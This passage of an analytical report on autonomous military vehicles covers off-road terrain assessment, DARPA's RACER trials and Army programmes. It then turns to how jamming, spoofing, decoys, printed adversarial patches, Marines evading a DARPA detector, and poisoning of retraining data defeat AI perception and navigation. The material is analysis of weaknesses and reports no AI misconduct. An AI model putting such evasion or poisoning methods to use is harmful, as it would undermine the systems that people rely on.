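Puddles and ditches can also look alike to lidar, though a puddle may be two centimetres deep and a ditch two metres. Still water reflects most of the lidar's light away from the sensor, and the near edge of a ditch hides its floor, so either can appear as a gap in the data. False alarms are common enough that *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* (2023) uses the number of falsely identified ditches as a measure of performance. It attributes these errors partly to imperfect perception and probably also to geometric reasoning that ignores how severe a ditch is and how fast the vehicle is moving.

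Cameras help because grass and rock look different. A classifier can label each patch "grass", "rock" or "mud", and the software can look up a difficulty score for each label. But the labels are often too coarse. *STONE Dataset* (2026) includes a scene in which low ground cover and a roadside bush both count as "vegetation", although a vehicle can drive over only the ground cover. Many systems therefore combine shape and appearance. Wu's *Overland AI*, an investor's profile of the company, describes a map with three layers: the ground surface, the objects standing on it, and anything overhead, such as branches. For each object, the software estimates whether the vehicle can push through or has to swerve.

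In *PIVOT*, Jiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps a robot to recognise what an object is. They drove a Clearpath Warthog, a small research robot, over a mixed route five times, for a total of about 6.4 kilometres. The robot first planned with geometry, and when it found no path, it sent lidar images of the blocked patch to GPT-5, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI. The model returned scores between 0 and 1 for expected power consumption, vibration and wheel slip, which the robot combined into a new penalty for crossing the patch.

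The team weighted each score by how well the model's predictions matched measurements from the robot's own driving. The squared correlations were 0.74 for power, 0.67 for vibration and 0.57 for slip, and dividing each by their sum gave weights of about 0.37, 0.34 and 0.29. The robot's share of autonomous driving rose from 59.6% with geometry alone to 97.0%, and the average distance between human interventions rose from 69 metres to 413.

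The robot queries GPT-5 only when it finds no path from geometry alone. The model can therefore correct the robot when it mistakes passable ground such as grass for an obstacle, but not when it mistakes a hazard such as flat, deep mud for safe ground. The robot also needs a connection to OpenAI's servers, which a vehicle near the front may not have. *AlphaTruck* (2026), which describes a one-fifth-scale off-road truck, rejects off-board computing for long missions because it adds delay and depends on a radio link.

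### Learning from the vehicle's own ride

Labelling by hand how every kind of ground affects every vehicle would take far too long, so self-supervised learning gets the labels from driving. The sensors record a patch of ground ahead, the vehicle drives over it a moment later, and the software attaches a measurement of the ride to the earlier recording. A neural network trained on enough of these pairs can predict the ride from the sensor data.

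In *How Does It Feel?* (2022), the measurement comes from an accelerometer. The cost of a patch is the total power of the vehicle's vertical shaking within a chosen band of frequencies:

cost = ∫ S(f) df, from f_min to f_max

S(f) is the power of the vertical acceleration at frequency f. The lower limit removes slow movements such as climbing a hill, and the upper limit removes sensor noise. The network also takes the vehicle's speed as an input, because a rut that hardly matters at 5 mph can damage the suspension at 25 mph.

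The main weakness is that a vehicle collects labels only for ground it has crossed, so it can't safely collect them for hazards such as cliffs. Engineers have to account for the worst hazards in some other way, such as a fixed limit on slope. The labels are also specific to the vehicle that produced them. A tracked vehicle may ride smoothly over a rut that shakes a two-ton buggy, but it may collapse a bank that holds the buggy.

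### Choosing a path by sampling

The software uses the cost map to plan a path. A common method is model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which repeats this cycle many times a second. It takes the steering and speed commands from its previous plan and generates hundreds or thousands of random variations on them. A model of the vehicle predicts where each variation would lead over the next few seconds, and the software adds up the costs along each predicted path. It then averages the commands from all the variations, giving more weight to those whose paths have lower total costs. The vehicle carries out the first part of the averaged plan, and the cycle starts again with new sensor data.

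For a path with cost S, the weight before scaling is:

weight = exp(−(S − S_min) / λ)

S_min is the lowest cost of any path. The software divides each weight by their sum so that the weights add up to 1. A small λ gives nearly all the weight to the lowest-cost path, while a larger λ spreads the weight more evenly among the paths.

Suppose there are only three candidate paths, and each metre carries a penalty of 1 for time plus a penalty for the ground. The straight path crosses 10 metres of tall grass. A purely geometric map might set the ground penalty for grass at 10 a metre, as if it were rock, whereas a map learned from driving might set it at 0.3. Both maps set it at 100 a metre for the two metres of ditch and at zero for bare dirt.

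| Path | Length | Total with the geometric map | Total with the learned map | Weight with the learned map, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on, through the grass | 20 m | 120 | 23 | 92% |
| Right, over bare dirt | 28 m | 28 | 28 | 8% |
| Left, across the ditch | 18 m | 218 | 218 | Practically 0% |

If the right-hand path needs 15 degrees of steering and the straight one none, the weighted average with the learned map is about one degree to the right, and the vehicle drives through the grass. With the geometric map, the right-hand path gets practically all the weight, so the vehicle steers the full 15 degrees and drives eight metres further than it had to. The planner worked as intended in both cases, and the results differed only because the two maps penalised grass differently.

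Averaging can also lead the vehicle into an obstacle such as a tree, if one good path passes to the left of it and another to the right. This is less likely because the software generates the paths by varying its previous plan, so most of them usually pass on the same side.

The method is fast enough to run aboard a vehicle. *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (2017) reports more than 100 kilometres of driving by a robot car on a dirt track, at target speeds of up to 11 metres per second (25 mph). The track was the same on every lap, so the trial tested control but barely tested terrain assessment. MPPI plans only a few seconds ahead, so it could steer a vehicle into a dead-end valley. In *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026), a separate long-range planner therefore picks waypoints, and the Army Research Laboratory's software uses MPPI to drive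 between them. The researchers tested this on a Warthog at up to 2 metres per second.

Higher speeds require the software to assess the ground further ahead and more quickly. *RoadRunner M&M* (2024) describes off-road software from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that took half a second to turn sensor data into traversability estimates. At 30 mph, a vehicle travels 6.7 metres in that time, before the brakes take effect. The software could also be unreliable at long range, where lidar points are sparse.

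### What tracks, weight and a turret change

Most off-road research uses light wheeled vehicles, and some of it does not carry over to armour. A car turns by pointing its front wheels, but a tracked vehicle turns by running its tracks at different speeds:

turn rate = (right track speed − left track speed) / distance between the tracks

If the right track moves at 5 metres per second, the left moves at 4, and the tracks are 2.5 metres apart, the vehicle turns left at 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) per second. If the right track then loses a tenth of its speed to slip, the difference in speed between the tracks falls from 1 to 0.5 metres per second and the vehicle turns only half as fast. *MAGIC-VFM* (2024) notes that slip occurs both between the track and the ground and between the track and the sprocket that drives it, which makes a full model very complex. It instead uses a simplified model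 and a controller that adapts using learned information about the ground.

BAE Systems had a more basic problem with its tracked troop carrier, the Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle (AMPV), because the autonomy software did not allow for how a heavy tracked vehicle turns. According to Defense Daily's *BAE Systems Rolls Out New Autonomous AMPV* (2026), vice president Bill Sheehy said that a car slows for a turn, but a heavy tracked vehicle needs extra power and may run one track backwards.

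Weight affects stopping less directly than one might expect. The distance is roughly:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2 × μ × g)

where v is speed, t the delay before braking, μ the grip of the ground and g the acceleration of gravity. At 30 mph, with a half-second delay, the result is about 25 metres for a grip of 0.5 and 37 metres for a grip of 0.3, which might represent dry and wet dirt. Mass does not appear because a heavier vehicle also presses harder on the ground. But this holds only as long as the brakes can absorb the energy and the soil doesn't give way. A 12-ton vehicle has six times the energy of a 2-ton one at the same speed, and will do far more damage to anything it fails to stop for.

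A turret adds weight high up, so the vehicle rolls over more easily on a slope. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) deals with safe driving at the limits of a vehicle's mobility, but its physical tests used a light Polaris MRZR with a terrain map prepared in advance and a position accurate to a few centimetres. Those tests provide some evidence about control but none about whether a vehicle can recognise a dangerous slope in time. A long gun can also hit a tree that the hull would clear. The turret obstructs the view of sensors on the hull, and if the sensors are on the turret, the software must correct every measurement for the turret's angle.

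The hull creates blind spots too. If a lidar sits half a metre above a two-metre-high roof and one metre in from its edge, the lowest beam that clears the edge reaches the ground four metres from the hull. One metre from the hull, the lidar misses everything below 1.5 metres, including a kneeling soldier. Sensors at the corners can cover the gap, but they are more exposed to mud, branches and bullets.

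Infantry walk beside armoured vehicles, shelter behind them and lie down when shot at, often in tall grass that a learned cost map rates as easy to cross. A vehicle set to stop for every doubtful shape in the grass may halt under fire, but a less cautious setting raises the chance that it runs over a soldier. Robotaxis involve a similar trade-off over objects such as plastic bags, but people seldom lie in their path.

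### DARPA's RACER programme

RACER, short for Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency, has produced most of the official American results on fast off-road driving. DARPA started it in 2021 and ran eight experiments before it announced the programme's approaching end in January 2026. Teams from universities and NASA installed their software on identical wheeled Polaris buggies of about two tons, which made their results comparable. According to DARPA (2022), each buggy's sensors and computers collected four terabytes of data an hour. The programme later added the RACER Heavy Platform, a 12-ton tracked vehicle based on Textron's M5.

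| Experiment | Vehicle | Driving | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: California, spring 2022 | Light | More than 40 runs of about 2 miles | Just under 20 mph |
| Third: California, March 2023 | Light | More than 55 runs, 246 miles in total | About 25 mph |
| Fourth: Texas, late 2023 | Light | More than 30 runs, over 150 miles in total | Up to 30 mph |
| Fourth: Texas, late 2023 | Heavy, tracked | Over 30 miles in a route-following mode | Not stated |

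The first row comes from DARPA (2022). For the third experiment, DARPA's *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) also gives the time on the course, 24.6 hours, so the average speed was 10 mph. That is less than half the top speed but about 1.8 times what DARPA had called the limit of earlier systems. The desert courses had rocks, bushes, ditches and trees. The vehicles were empty for the first time, and a safety operator followed in a chase vehicle.

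The fourth experiment provides better evidence that the software can cope with a new place. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) reports that neither team had driven in the area, received sensor data from it or practised there before the official courses. The light vehicles handled dense vegetation, slopes, obstructed ditches and creek crossings, and did equally well at night. The teams could improve their software on site during the experiment, so the later runs were a less strict test than the first.

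DARPA's announcements of the third and fourth experiments do not give the number of interventions per mile or kilometre. An intervention usually means that a safety operator has to stop or steer the vehicle because the software has made a poor or dangerous decision. DARPA said that the teams had reduced interventions and that it wanted fewer in the second phase. Without a rate, the published speeds and distances are not enough to judge how useful the vehicles are. A vehicle that averages 10 mph with one intervention every 50 miles is close to useful, but one that needs help every half-mile still needs a full-time operator.

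The heavy vehicle's 30 miles are also much weaker evidence than the light vehicles' 150. DARPA used those 30 miles to test low-level control and collect data. In October 2025, Army engineers at Fort Hood in Texas paired the heavy vehicle with a rocket that drags a line of explosives across a minefield to clear a path. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) presents this as proof that the technology can change how the Army protects its soldiers, but gives no speed, distance or number of interventions. In any case, a main battle tank such as the Abrams weighs five or six times as much as the RACER Heavy Platform.

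A month later, soldiers playing the enemy in a live exercise sent the light vehicles on long-range reconnaissance. DARPA considers the perception software to be RACER's most significant accomplishment, and compares it to a driver who doesn't brake at the crest of a hill because roads rarely end there. The software predicts ground that the sensors can't yet measure, and slows the vehicle when it is uncertain. This allows higher speeds, but experience from peacetime terrain is a poor guide to the ground behind a crest if artillery hit that ground the night before. Stuart Young, who managed the programme, said that retraining for new terrain can take a day instead of weeks. Faster retraining helps a unit on the move, but raises the same problem as updating a jet's software overnight.

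### Squad vehicles and other light vehicles with soldiers

In 2025 the US Army awarded a total of about $15.5 million to Overland AI, Forterra and Scout AI to fit their software to Infantry Squad Vehicles, which have no armour. Forterra is a Maryland company whose AutoDrive software also runs on several of the vehicles below. Taylor (2025) reported in *Army selects three companies for UxS autonomy integration on infantry squad vehicles* that the Army wanted prototypes for soldiers to try in May 2026. Scout AI planned to have a separate company, Edge Case Research, validate the safety of its system.

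The Army does not appear to have published results from the May trials, so it is unclear how often soldiers had to take over or whether they were willing to walk near the vehicles in the dark.

The Army had reason to be careful. Army Times' *Army picks 3 startups to fast-track self-driving squad vehicle* quotes Maj. Gen. Glenn Dean, then in charge of the Army's ground combat vehicle programmes, on a 2024 assessment that "industry is nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy". Forterra, Overland AI and the truck company Kodiak were all working with the Army on off-road autonomy at the time. Dean added that the tests so far had been on trails and unimproved roads, not truly off road.

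Overland AI has since reported several exercises with its own light vehicle, the ULTRA, which carries about 1,000 pounds. Overland AI (2026) says that four ULTRAs spent a month with a brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division in Louisiana and cut resupply times by about half. The announcement gives no baseline for that figure. On their own initiative, the soldiers sent one ULTRA as a decoy so that another could carry supplies eight kilometres to a sniper team.

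In Morocco that spring, soldiers used two ULTRAs to practise an attack. One provided covering fire from a remotely operated weapon station while the other cleared a wire obstacle alongside soldiers on foot (Overland AI (2026)). The announcement leaves out how far the soldiers stayed from the vehicles and who was steering. The company also fitted its software to a prototype of ROGUE-Fires, the Marine Corps missile carrier that Kodiak has a contract to automate. Overland AI (2026) claims that the prototype drove for several hours over mixed terrain without intervention. A distance would have been more informative than a duration, which may include time when the vehicle was stationary.

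The results of Army trials are less flattering. In November 2026, soldiers in Hawaii tried supply and casualty-evacuation robots from six companies. MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements* reports that some lacked the mobility for the terrain or carried their weight too high to be stable. Planning software cannot make up for these faults, so there is good reason to test the whole vehicle where soldiers will use it. The Army gave the companies about 45 days to improve their systems before the next assessment.

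### The Robotic Combat Vehicle and the goals for fiscal 2028

The Army's main plan for uncrewed fighting vehicles was the Robotic Combat Vehicle, a purpose-built machine, but it cancelled the purchase in 2025. Army Times reports that the Army chose to focus on autonomy that could work on many vehicles. Some of the work survived. The M5 chassis from the Army's earlier experiments became the RACER Heavy Platform, and Wu writes that Overland AI had received $18.6 million to develop driving software for the cancelled vehicle.

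Buying software separately makes sense because the Army doesn't have to commit to one chassis. But the vehicle model and the learned costs depend on the vehicle, as BAE Systems found with its tracks. Each new type will need its own tuning and testing, and the heaviest vehicles will probably need the most because developers have the least experience with them.

The National Law Review's summary of the Army's guidance of 1 October 2026 lists six areas for faster fielding by fiscal 2028, which ends in September 2028: autonomous fires (artillery and missiles), combat vehicles, resupply by watercraft, breaching, reconnaissance and target acquisition, and teams of crewed and uncrewed systems. The summary gives no quantities and doesn't define "combat vehicle", so the Army might be able to meet the goal with two-ton buggies carrying machine guns, without automating any armour.

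Breaching is probably the most realistic land goal. The route is short, the risk to a crew is very high, and friendly soldiers can stay behind the vehicle until it clears the lane. In August the Army chose Forterra as a prime contractor for autonomous breaching. Military Times' *Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions* (2026) describes the company's vehicle, a Ford F-250 pickup that launches an explosive line, then drives through the area. It drove autonomously in a demonstration at Fort Bragg while an automated turret shot down attacking drones. However, an Army captain called the trucks "semi-autonomous", and an operator can take control.

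### Armour, and ground robots in Ukraine

No army is publicly known to have a self-driving main battle tank in service. Russia's Uran-9, a tracked combat robot sent to Syria, was much lighter than a tank and depended on remote operators. The BAE Systems troop carrier is one of the more serious attempts to automate a heavy vehicle that the US Army already uses. The company showed it with Forterra's software in October 2026 and planned a first demonstration for February 2027. Sheehy told Defense Daily, "We aren't at full autonomy yet."

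He proposes that the vehicle drive itself from a fairly secure area to the last covered position before an attack. The crew could rest on the way and would still be aboard for the attack. Commanders could also use the vehicle for repeated supply runs. Both jobs avoid the hardest part of armoured driving, which is moving among infantry in contact with the enemy.

Ukraine has much more experience of using ground robots in combat, but mainly with light ones. These carry ammunition and wounded soldiers and lay mines, and some carry machine guns or explosives. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers in an attack that used only flying drones and ground robots. Operators drive most such robots remotely, so Ukraine's experience is evidence that armed ground robots can be useful, but only weak evidence about autonomous driving. Remote driving is attractive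 because a person can tell grass from rock on a video feed, and the robot needs neither an expensive lidar nor a powerful computer. But remote driving needs a working link, which the enemy will try to jam.

American autonomy software has also reached the war in Ukraine. A Forterra spokesperson told Military Times that the company had completed 88 missions to evacuate wounded Ukrainian soldiers from the front. The company's count does not separate trips the software drove from those an operator drove.

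## What jamming, deception and an adapting enemy do to autonomy

Few trials so far have let an opponent interfere freely with the machine's navigation, radio or sensors. In a war the enemy will try to disrupt all three, often without needing to damage the machine. Most of the public evidence comes from Ukraine and concerns small drones. A CCA flies higher and carries better radios than these drones, and an armoured vehicle can usually stop, so the Ukrainian figures are only a rough guide to either.

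### Navigation without satellites

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are extremely weak by the time they reach the ground. Jamming means broadcasting noise on the same frequencies until the receiver can no longer detect the signals. Spoofing means broadcasting counterfeit signals so that the receiver calculates a false position. Jamming is easier to do than spoofing and easier to notice, because a jammed receiver stops producing a position, while the planner keeps steering by the false position from a well-spoofed one.

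IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes spoofing that makes a drone's satellite receiver report a height far above the true one, so the drone destroys itself, presumably by descending into the ground. KrattWorks's Ghost Dragon, a reconnaissance quadcopter, compares its satellite position with its onboard sensors to detect spoofing. Its receiver can also switch among the American, European, Chinese and Russian satellite systems. Switching probably helps less against noise jamming, because the four systems use neighbouring frequencies and one jammer can cover them all.

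Without satellites, most military machines fall back on inertial navigation. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure every change in speed and direction, and the software adds these up to keep track of position. An enemy can't jam this because it needs no outside signal. But a small constant error in the measured acceleration, called a bias, builds up into an error in speed and then a much larger one in position. Over short periods:

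position error = ½ × bias × time²

A bias of 0.001 m/s², about a ten-thousandth of gravity, gives an error of 1.8 metres after one minute, 45 metres after five and 180 metres after ten. The formula works for about the first 15 minutes. After that, the error from this bias begins to swing back and forth instead of growing, so the formula overstates it, although gyroscope errors add to the total.

An error of 180 metres hardly matters to a jet on patrol, but it is enough to make the jet miss a runway. For a vehicle following a cleared lane through a minefield, even 1.8 metres may be too much. Unlike the jet, though, the vehicle can stop, and whenever it does, its software can reset the measured speed to zero. This removes the accumulated error in speed, but not the error in position.

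Engineers use several aids to correct the drift:

- **Terrain navigation** compares the heights of the ground along the route with a stored map. An aircraft gets those heights by subtracting its height above the ground, which a downward-pointing radar measures, from its altitude. It works well over hills and badly over plains or the sea.
- **Visual navigation** matches camera images with satellite photographs or known landmarks, as the Ghost Dragon does. Cloud, snow and darkness make this harder, and so does shelling that has flattened the landmarks.
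- **Magnetic navigation** uses the slight variations in the Earth's magnetic field from place to place. An enemy can hardly jam it from a distance, because the field of a magnet weakens with the cube of the distance. However, the machine's own metal and wiring disturb the measurement, which is a serious problem in a tank, and good magnetic maps don't exist everywhere.

Robotaxis that match lidar readings against their stored maps can keep track of their position even in a tunnel. The same software could help a military vehicle that has lost its satellite signal, as long as somebody has mapped the area recently and the vehicle can risk using its lidar.

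GMLRS, an American guided artillery rocket that combines satellite and inertial navigation, became much less effective in Ukraine as Russia adapted. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports data that the Ukrainian military gave to researchers from RUSI, a London defence think tank. The share of rockets that hit their targets fell from nearly 70% in 2022 to around 30% in 2023–2024, and was often about 8% in 2025. Militarnyi says jamming played a significant role in the decline, though Russian air defences also shot down some of the rockets. GMLRS needs no radio link to an operator in flight, but on-board guidance is still vulnerable to jamming if it relies on satellites.

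### What a broken radio link takes away

The operator of a remotely piloted drone sends it a small stream of commands and receives video, which takes far more data. The video link is the weaker of the two. According to GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war*, it remains an acute vulnerability for both sides in Ukraine, because almost every first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small craft flown through its camera, depends on it. Jamming the control link has done less lasting harm. Russian forces seem much better at blocking it with noise than at sending fake commands, and Ukrainian units have adapted their cheap drones to exploit gaps in the jamming.

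An autonomous jet or supply vehicle can keep moving without video, but if its link breaks, it also stops receiving new orders, cancellations of attacks and the latest positions of friendly troops. Even if the track ahead was reported empty in the last update, a platoon 1.7 kilometres away, walking at 5 km/h, could reach it in about 20 minutes.

An enemy can interrupt any decision that depends on a data link, so designers have good reason to move decisions on board. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, gives the example of Ukraine's TFL-1 guidance module. After a human chooses the target, the module can carry on by itself if jamming breaks the link. It is harder to decide what a vehicle with neither a target nor an unfinished order should do when the link breaks, and the answer depends on whether it can safely stop.

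The owner of a link can also switch it off. Russian developers began fitting Starlink satellite terminals to drones on a large scale, which extended the range of FPV drones and let Russia threaten more Ukrainian supply lines in January 2026. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, blocked Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, wrote that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to hit those supply lines.

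Some FPV drones avoid jamming without relying on autonomy. They trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands in place of a radio signal. But the cable can snag and limits the drone's range, and a fast jet can't trail one at all. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) also warned that Russia would keep using plenty of radio-controlled drones alongside the cabled ones.

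### Sensors that reveal their user

Lidar and radar are active sensors, which send out light or radio waves and measure what comes back. Cameras and thermal imagers are passive and only receive. Robotaxis can use lidar freely because nobody is trying to target them. On a battlefield, an enemy with night-vision equipment may see the pulses from many lidars and fire at their source.

Radar has the same problem over longer distances. Its signal spreads out on the way to the target, and the echo spreads out again on the way back:

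signal strength at the enemy's receiver ∝ 1 / distance²

strength of the returning echo ∝ 1 / distance⁴

Doubling the distance between a radar and an enemy cuts the radar signal reaching the enemy to a quarter and the echo returning to the radar to a sixteenth. An enemy with a suitable receiver can therefore often detect a radar long before the radar detects the enemy, although some radars disguise their signals to make this harder.

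Air defence crews already have to choose between seeing and hiding. Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine's deep strikes hit their targets* (2025) reports that Russian crews learned to switch off their radars at critical moments to survive HARMs, missiles that home in on radar signals. An autonomous vehicle that switches off its lidar and radar for the same reason has to judge distances with cameras. With a pair of cameras, the error is roughly:

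distance error = distance² × matching error / (focal length × camera spacing)

Suppose the cameras are half a metre apart, with a focal length equivalent to 1,000 pixels, and the software matches points in the two images to within a quarter of a pixel. The error in measured distance is then 5 centimetres at 10 metres but 1.25 metres at 50 metres, whereas a lidar is typically accurate to a few centimetres at both distances. A vehicle without lidar will therefore need to drive more slowly. It may have to approach the enemy with its lidar off, and test runs with the lidar on are weak evidence of how well it will drive that way.

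Smoke and dust scatter the light that lidar and ordinary cameras rely on, and tracked vehicles raise plenty of dust of their own. A dense cloud can even show up as a wall in lidar data. Thermal imagers see through many kinds of dust and thin smoke, though armies also make smoke that blocks infrared. Radar gets through best, but it shows much less detail and its transmissions give away the vehicle.

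Camouflage and decoys need no electronics. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, puts the share of decoys among the drones in Russia's attacks of December 2025 at 38%, slightly lower than before. Most were Gerberas. A defender who can't tell decoys from armed drones has to fire interceptors at both. Road traffic has no real equivalent, since hardly anyone builds decoys to mislead robotaxis.

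People can also be good at finding a detector's weaknesses. In an older experiment, a squad of US Marines needed only a day to work out how to get past a DARPA system for detecting people, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, which takes the story from a book by Paul Scharre. Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes* adds that two of the eight somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid in a box and another dressed as a tree. The system detected none of them. A current detector would probably do better against a cardboard box, but soldiers would also have more than a day to experiment.

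### Patterns printed to fool a detector

An adversarial pattern is a printed design that makes a neural network misread an image. To a person it looks like a strange poster, but it may lower a detector's confidence that the car underneath is a car. Such patterns can work very well when researchers paste them into digital images, but physical tests have had mixed results.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report that adversarial patches had fairly strong effects on the detection of real cars, filmed from about 40 metres up beside a street and from a drone about 60 metres above a car park. The detector was YOLOv3, a widely used but dated model, and the attackers knew everything about it. In the street, patches on the car's roof cut the detector's average confidence to between 19.7% and 34.3% of its normal value. In the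 car park, one patch in sunlight cut it to 74.6%. Patches laid around the car had worked best in digital images, but in the street they cut confidence only to 42.9% and 74.8% of normal.

Woo and Lee credit their table of physical results to an earlier study, so it is probably not new evidence. A drop in confidence also makes the detector miss a car only if the score falls below the software's threshold. If the pattern cuts confidence from its normal 0.9 to 0.27, for example, the car disappears if the software ignores scores below 0.5. A cautious designer could lower that threshold, but this would cause more false alarms.

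Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, found no clear effect in a small physical test. They photographed two die-cast model vehicles with and without a printed pattern, at distances equivalent to heights of roughly 12 to 49 metres. In the 21 pairs of photographs within the range they had simulated, the pattern never hid the vehicle. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − p)²¹, which falls to 5% when p is 13.3%. The test therefore rules out success rates above about 13%, but not the 12.1% rate from their simulation. The 21 pairs came from only seven poses and were not independent, so even the 13% limit makes the test look more conclusive than it is.

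The simulations also suggest that the attack works much less well when the camera is higher. Against one model that labels the pixels belonging to vehicles, the success rate fell from 69% at 19–30 metres to under 4% at 50–63 metres, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. A design tailored to a single image, even when limited to printable colours, stopped 26% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area it covered from being labelled as part of the vehicle. That figure fell to 3% for a design meant to work on every vehicle, which an attacker would need if they couldn't predict the camera's exact view.

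Both studies tested civilian software that detects vehicles in overhead images. They are relevant to a drone or jet searching for tanks, but not to a tank's own sensors recognising a ditch. On this evidence, ordinary smoke, nets and decoys are probably a bigger threat than adversarial patterns for now, because they also work against humans and the enemy can use them without knowing anything about the software.

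### Average risk and worst-case risk

The situations a robotaxi meets next month will resemble those it met last month. Its risk is an average over them:

average risk = Σ P(s) × f(s)

Here s is a situation, P(s) is how often it occurs, f(s) is the chance that the software fails in it, and Σ means adding up over all situations. A situation that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to the total, even if the software always fails in it. New roads or a wet winter change P(s), but nobody changes it on purpose to cause crashes.

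In combat, the enemy has a great deal of influence over which situations occur. The relevant figure is the highest risk that the enemy can bring about:

worst-case risk = maximum over a in A of Σ P_a(s) × f(s)

A is the set of actions within the enemy's means, such as laying smoke or jamming a valley, and P_a(s) is how often situation s occurs after action a. A is limited in this way because an enemy who could do anything would make every machine fail every time, and the figure would be useless for comparing machines.

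Suppose a detector always fails in 1% of scenes, say those with thin smoke and a low sun, and never fails in the rest. On a representative set of test scenes it scores 99%. Then the enemy learns about the weakness and begins to stage such scenes:

| Share of encounters the enemy manages to stage | Detector's failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 10% | 10.9% |
| 50% | 50.5% |
| 90% | 90.1% |

The detector is the same in every row, and more testing on representative scenes would only measure its 1% failure rate more precisely. Such tests could even lead a buyer to choose the wrong product. A second detector might fail in 3% of scenes because of random electronic faults that nobody outside the vehicle can trigger. It would look three times worse in testing, but against an enemy who can stage half the encounters, it would still fail 3% of the time, while the first detector would fail 50.5%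 of the time.

The problem is worse when many vehicles run the same software. Human crews differ, so a trick that fools one crew may not fool the next. But if a hundred vehicles run the same detector, an enemy who finds a weakness in one can usually exploit it in all of them, and they may all fail at the same time.

Missile defence is a real example of outcomes bunching together in this way, though for different reasons. RUSI's *Iskander*, an analysis of Russian missile attacks on Ukraine, notes that the defenders often intercept either every missile in an attack or none. An average interception rate of 50% could therefore mean that all the missiles get through in half the attacks, rather than half of them in every attack. RUSI concludes that planners probably can't just use the average when deciding how many missiles to send.

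### Machine guidance and countermeasures in Ukraine

The best evidence that autonomy helps against an adapting enemy comes from attack drones. Jamming tends to be worst near the target, where the pilot most needs the video. Machine-guidance software locks on to the target from further away and steers the last stretch itself. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. A unit could then use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. In combat, the software could lock on from an average of one kilometre, up from 300 metres earlier.

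These figures are rounded, and CSIS drew on interviews with officials and manufacturers, who have a stake in the technology. It does not describe a controlled comparison of similar crews attacking similar targets with and without the software. But the effect is large, and the explanation makes sense. Such drones were still rare at the time. Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when the country built nearly two million drones in total. The newsletter Trench Art has since described machine guidance of the final approach as widespread, starting with short-range FPV drones.

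The result carries over poorly to vehicles that have to be safe around friendly troops. A strike counts as a success if the drone gets within a "reasonable radius" of the target, and a miss may mean losing only the drone. A supply vehicle that succeeded only 80% of the time would endanger the troops around it. CSIS also found that Ukrainian companies had hardly begun to put autonomous navigation on ground vehicles.

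Russia and Ukraine respond quickly to each other's inventions. According to CSIS, an opponent can copy hardware within weeks, though encryption slows the copying of software. For about three years, dense air defences and jamming kept both sides from using aircraft or drones to attack supply routes behind the front. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russia then adapted its small drones to attack those routes before its summer 2025 offensive. Russia has also put jammers on some of its long-range Shahed drones to disrupt the interceptor drones sent against them. In Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*, a US analyst called the early results mixed. A jammer that works only some of the time can still be worth fitting to a cheap drone.

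CSIS says that target-recognition software can identify targets despite some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but only with continuous updates from real combat, because the enemy changes how it evades detection. A detector that did well in spring trials may be out of date by autumn.

### Cars have attackers too

One could fairly object that all this is a difference of degree. Cars face hackers, and interference with satellite navigation affects civilian aircraft and ships as well as armies. Robotaxis even have human opponents. In 2023, activists in San Francisco found that they could immobilise one at almost no cost by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet.

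The objection is right that the same formula applies to cars and tanks, since both face a mixture of ordinary and hostile situations. But how useful ordinary test results are depends on the proportions. If attackers stage one encounter in a thousand, the detector in the table fails 1.1% of the time instead of 1%, so the ordinary test result is still a good estimate. If they stage half, the actual failure rate is about fifty times the test result. A robotaxi company can also call the police or take its cars off the road for a week. Stopping a robotaxi gains an attacker little, whereas stopping an armoured vehicle in the open may be enough to let the enemy destroy it.

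Fast retraining is a stronger reply. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that they can update them quickly, and RACER's off-road software can reportedly adapt to new terrain in a day. If armies can fix each weakness soon after the enemy finds it, the worst case never lasts long. A simple model shows what this depends on:

share of time exposed = time to fix / (time for the enemy to find a weakness + time to fix)

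If the enemy needs 14 days to find a new weakness and the fix takes three, the vehicles are exposed about 18% of the time. If the fix takes a day to train and 29 days to test for safety, they are exposed 68% of the time. An army can get back to 18% by cutting the tests, but it would then be sending unchecked software to drive among its own soldiers. That risk is often acceptable for an expendable drone but much harder to justify for a 12-ton vehicle, so fast retraining will help such vehicles only if testing speeds up as well.

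Retraining on battlefield data also creates a risk of data poisoning. An enemy who can influence what the sensors record, or gain access to the stored data, can try to teach the next version something false.

### DARPA's attacks on military AI

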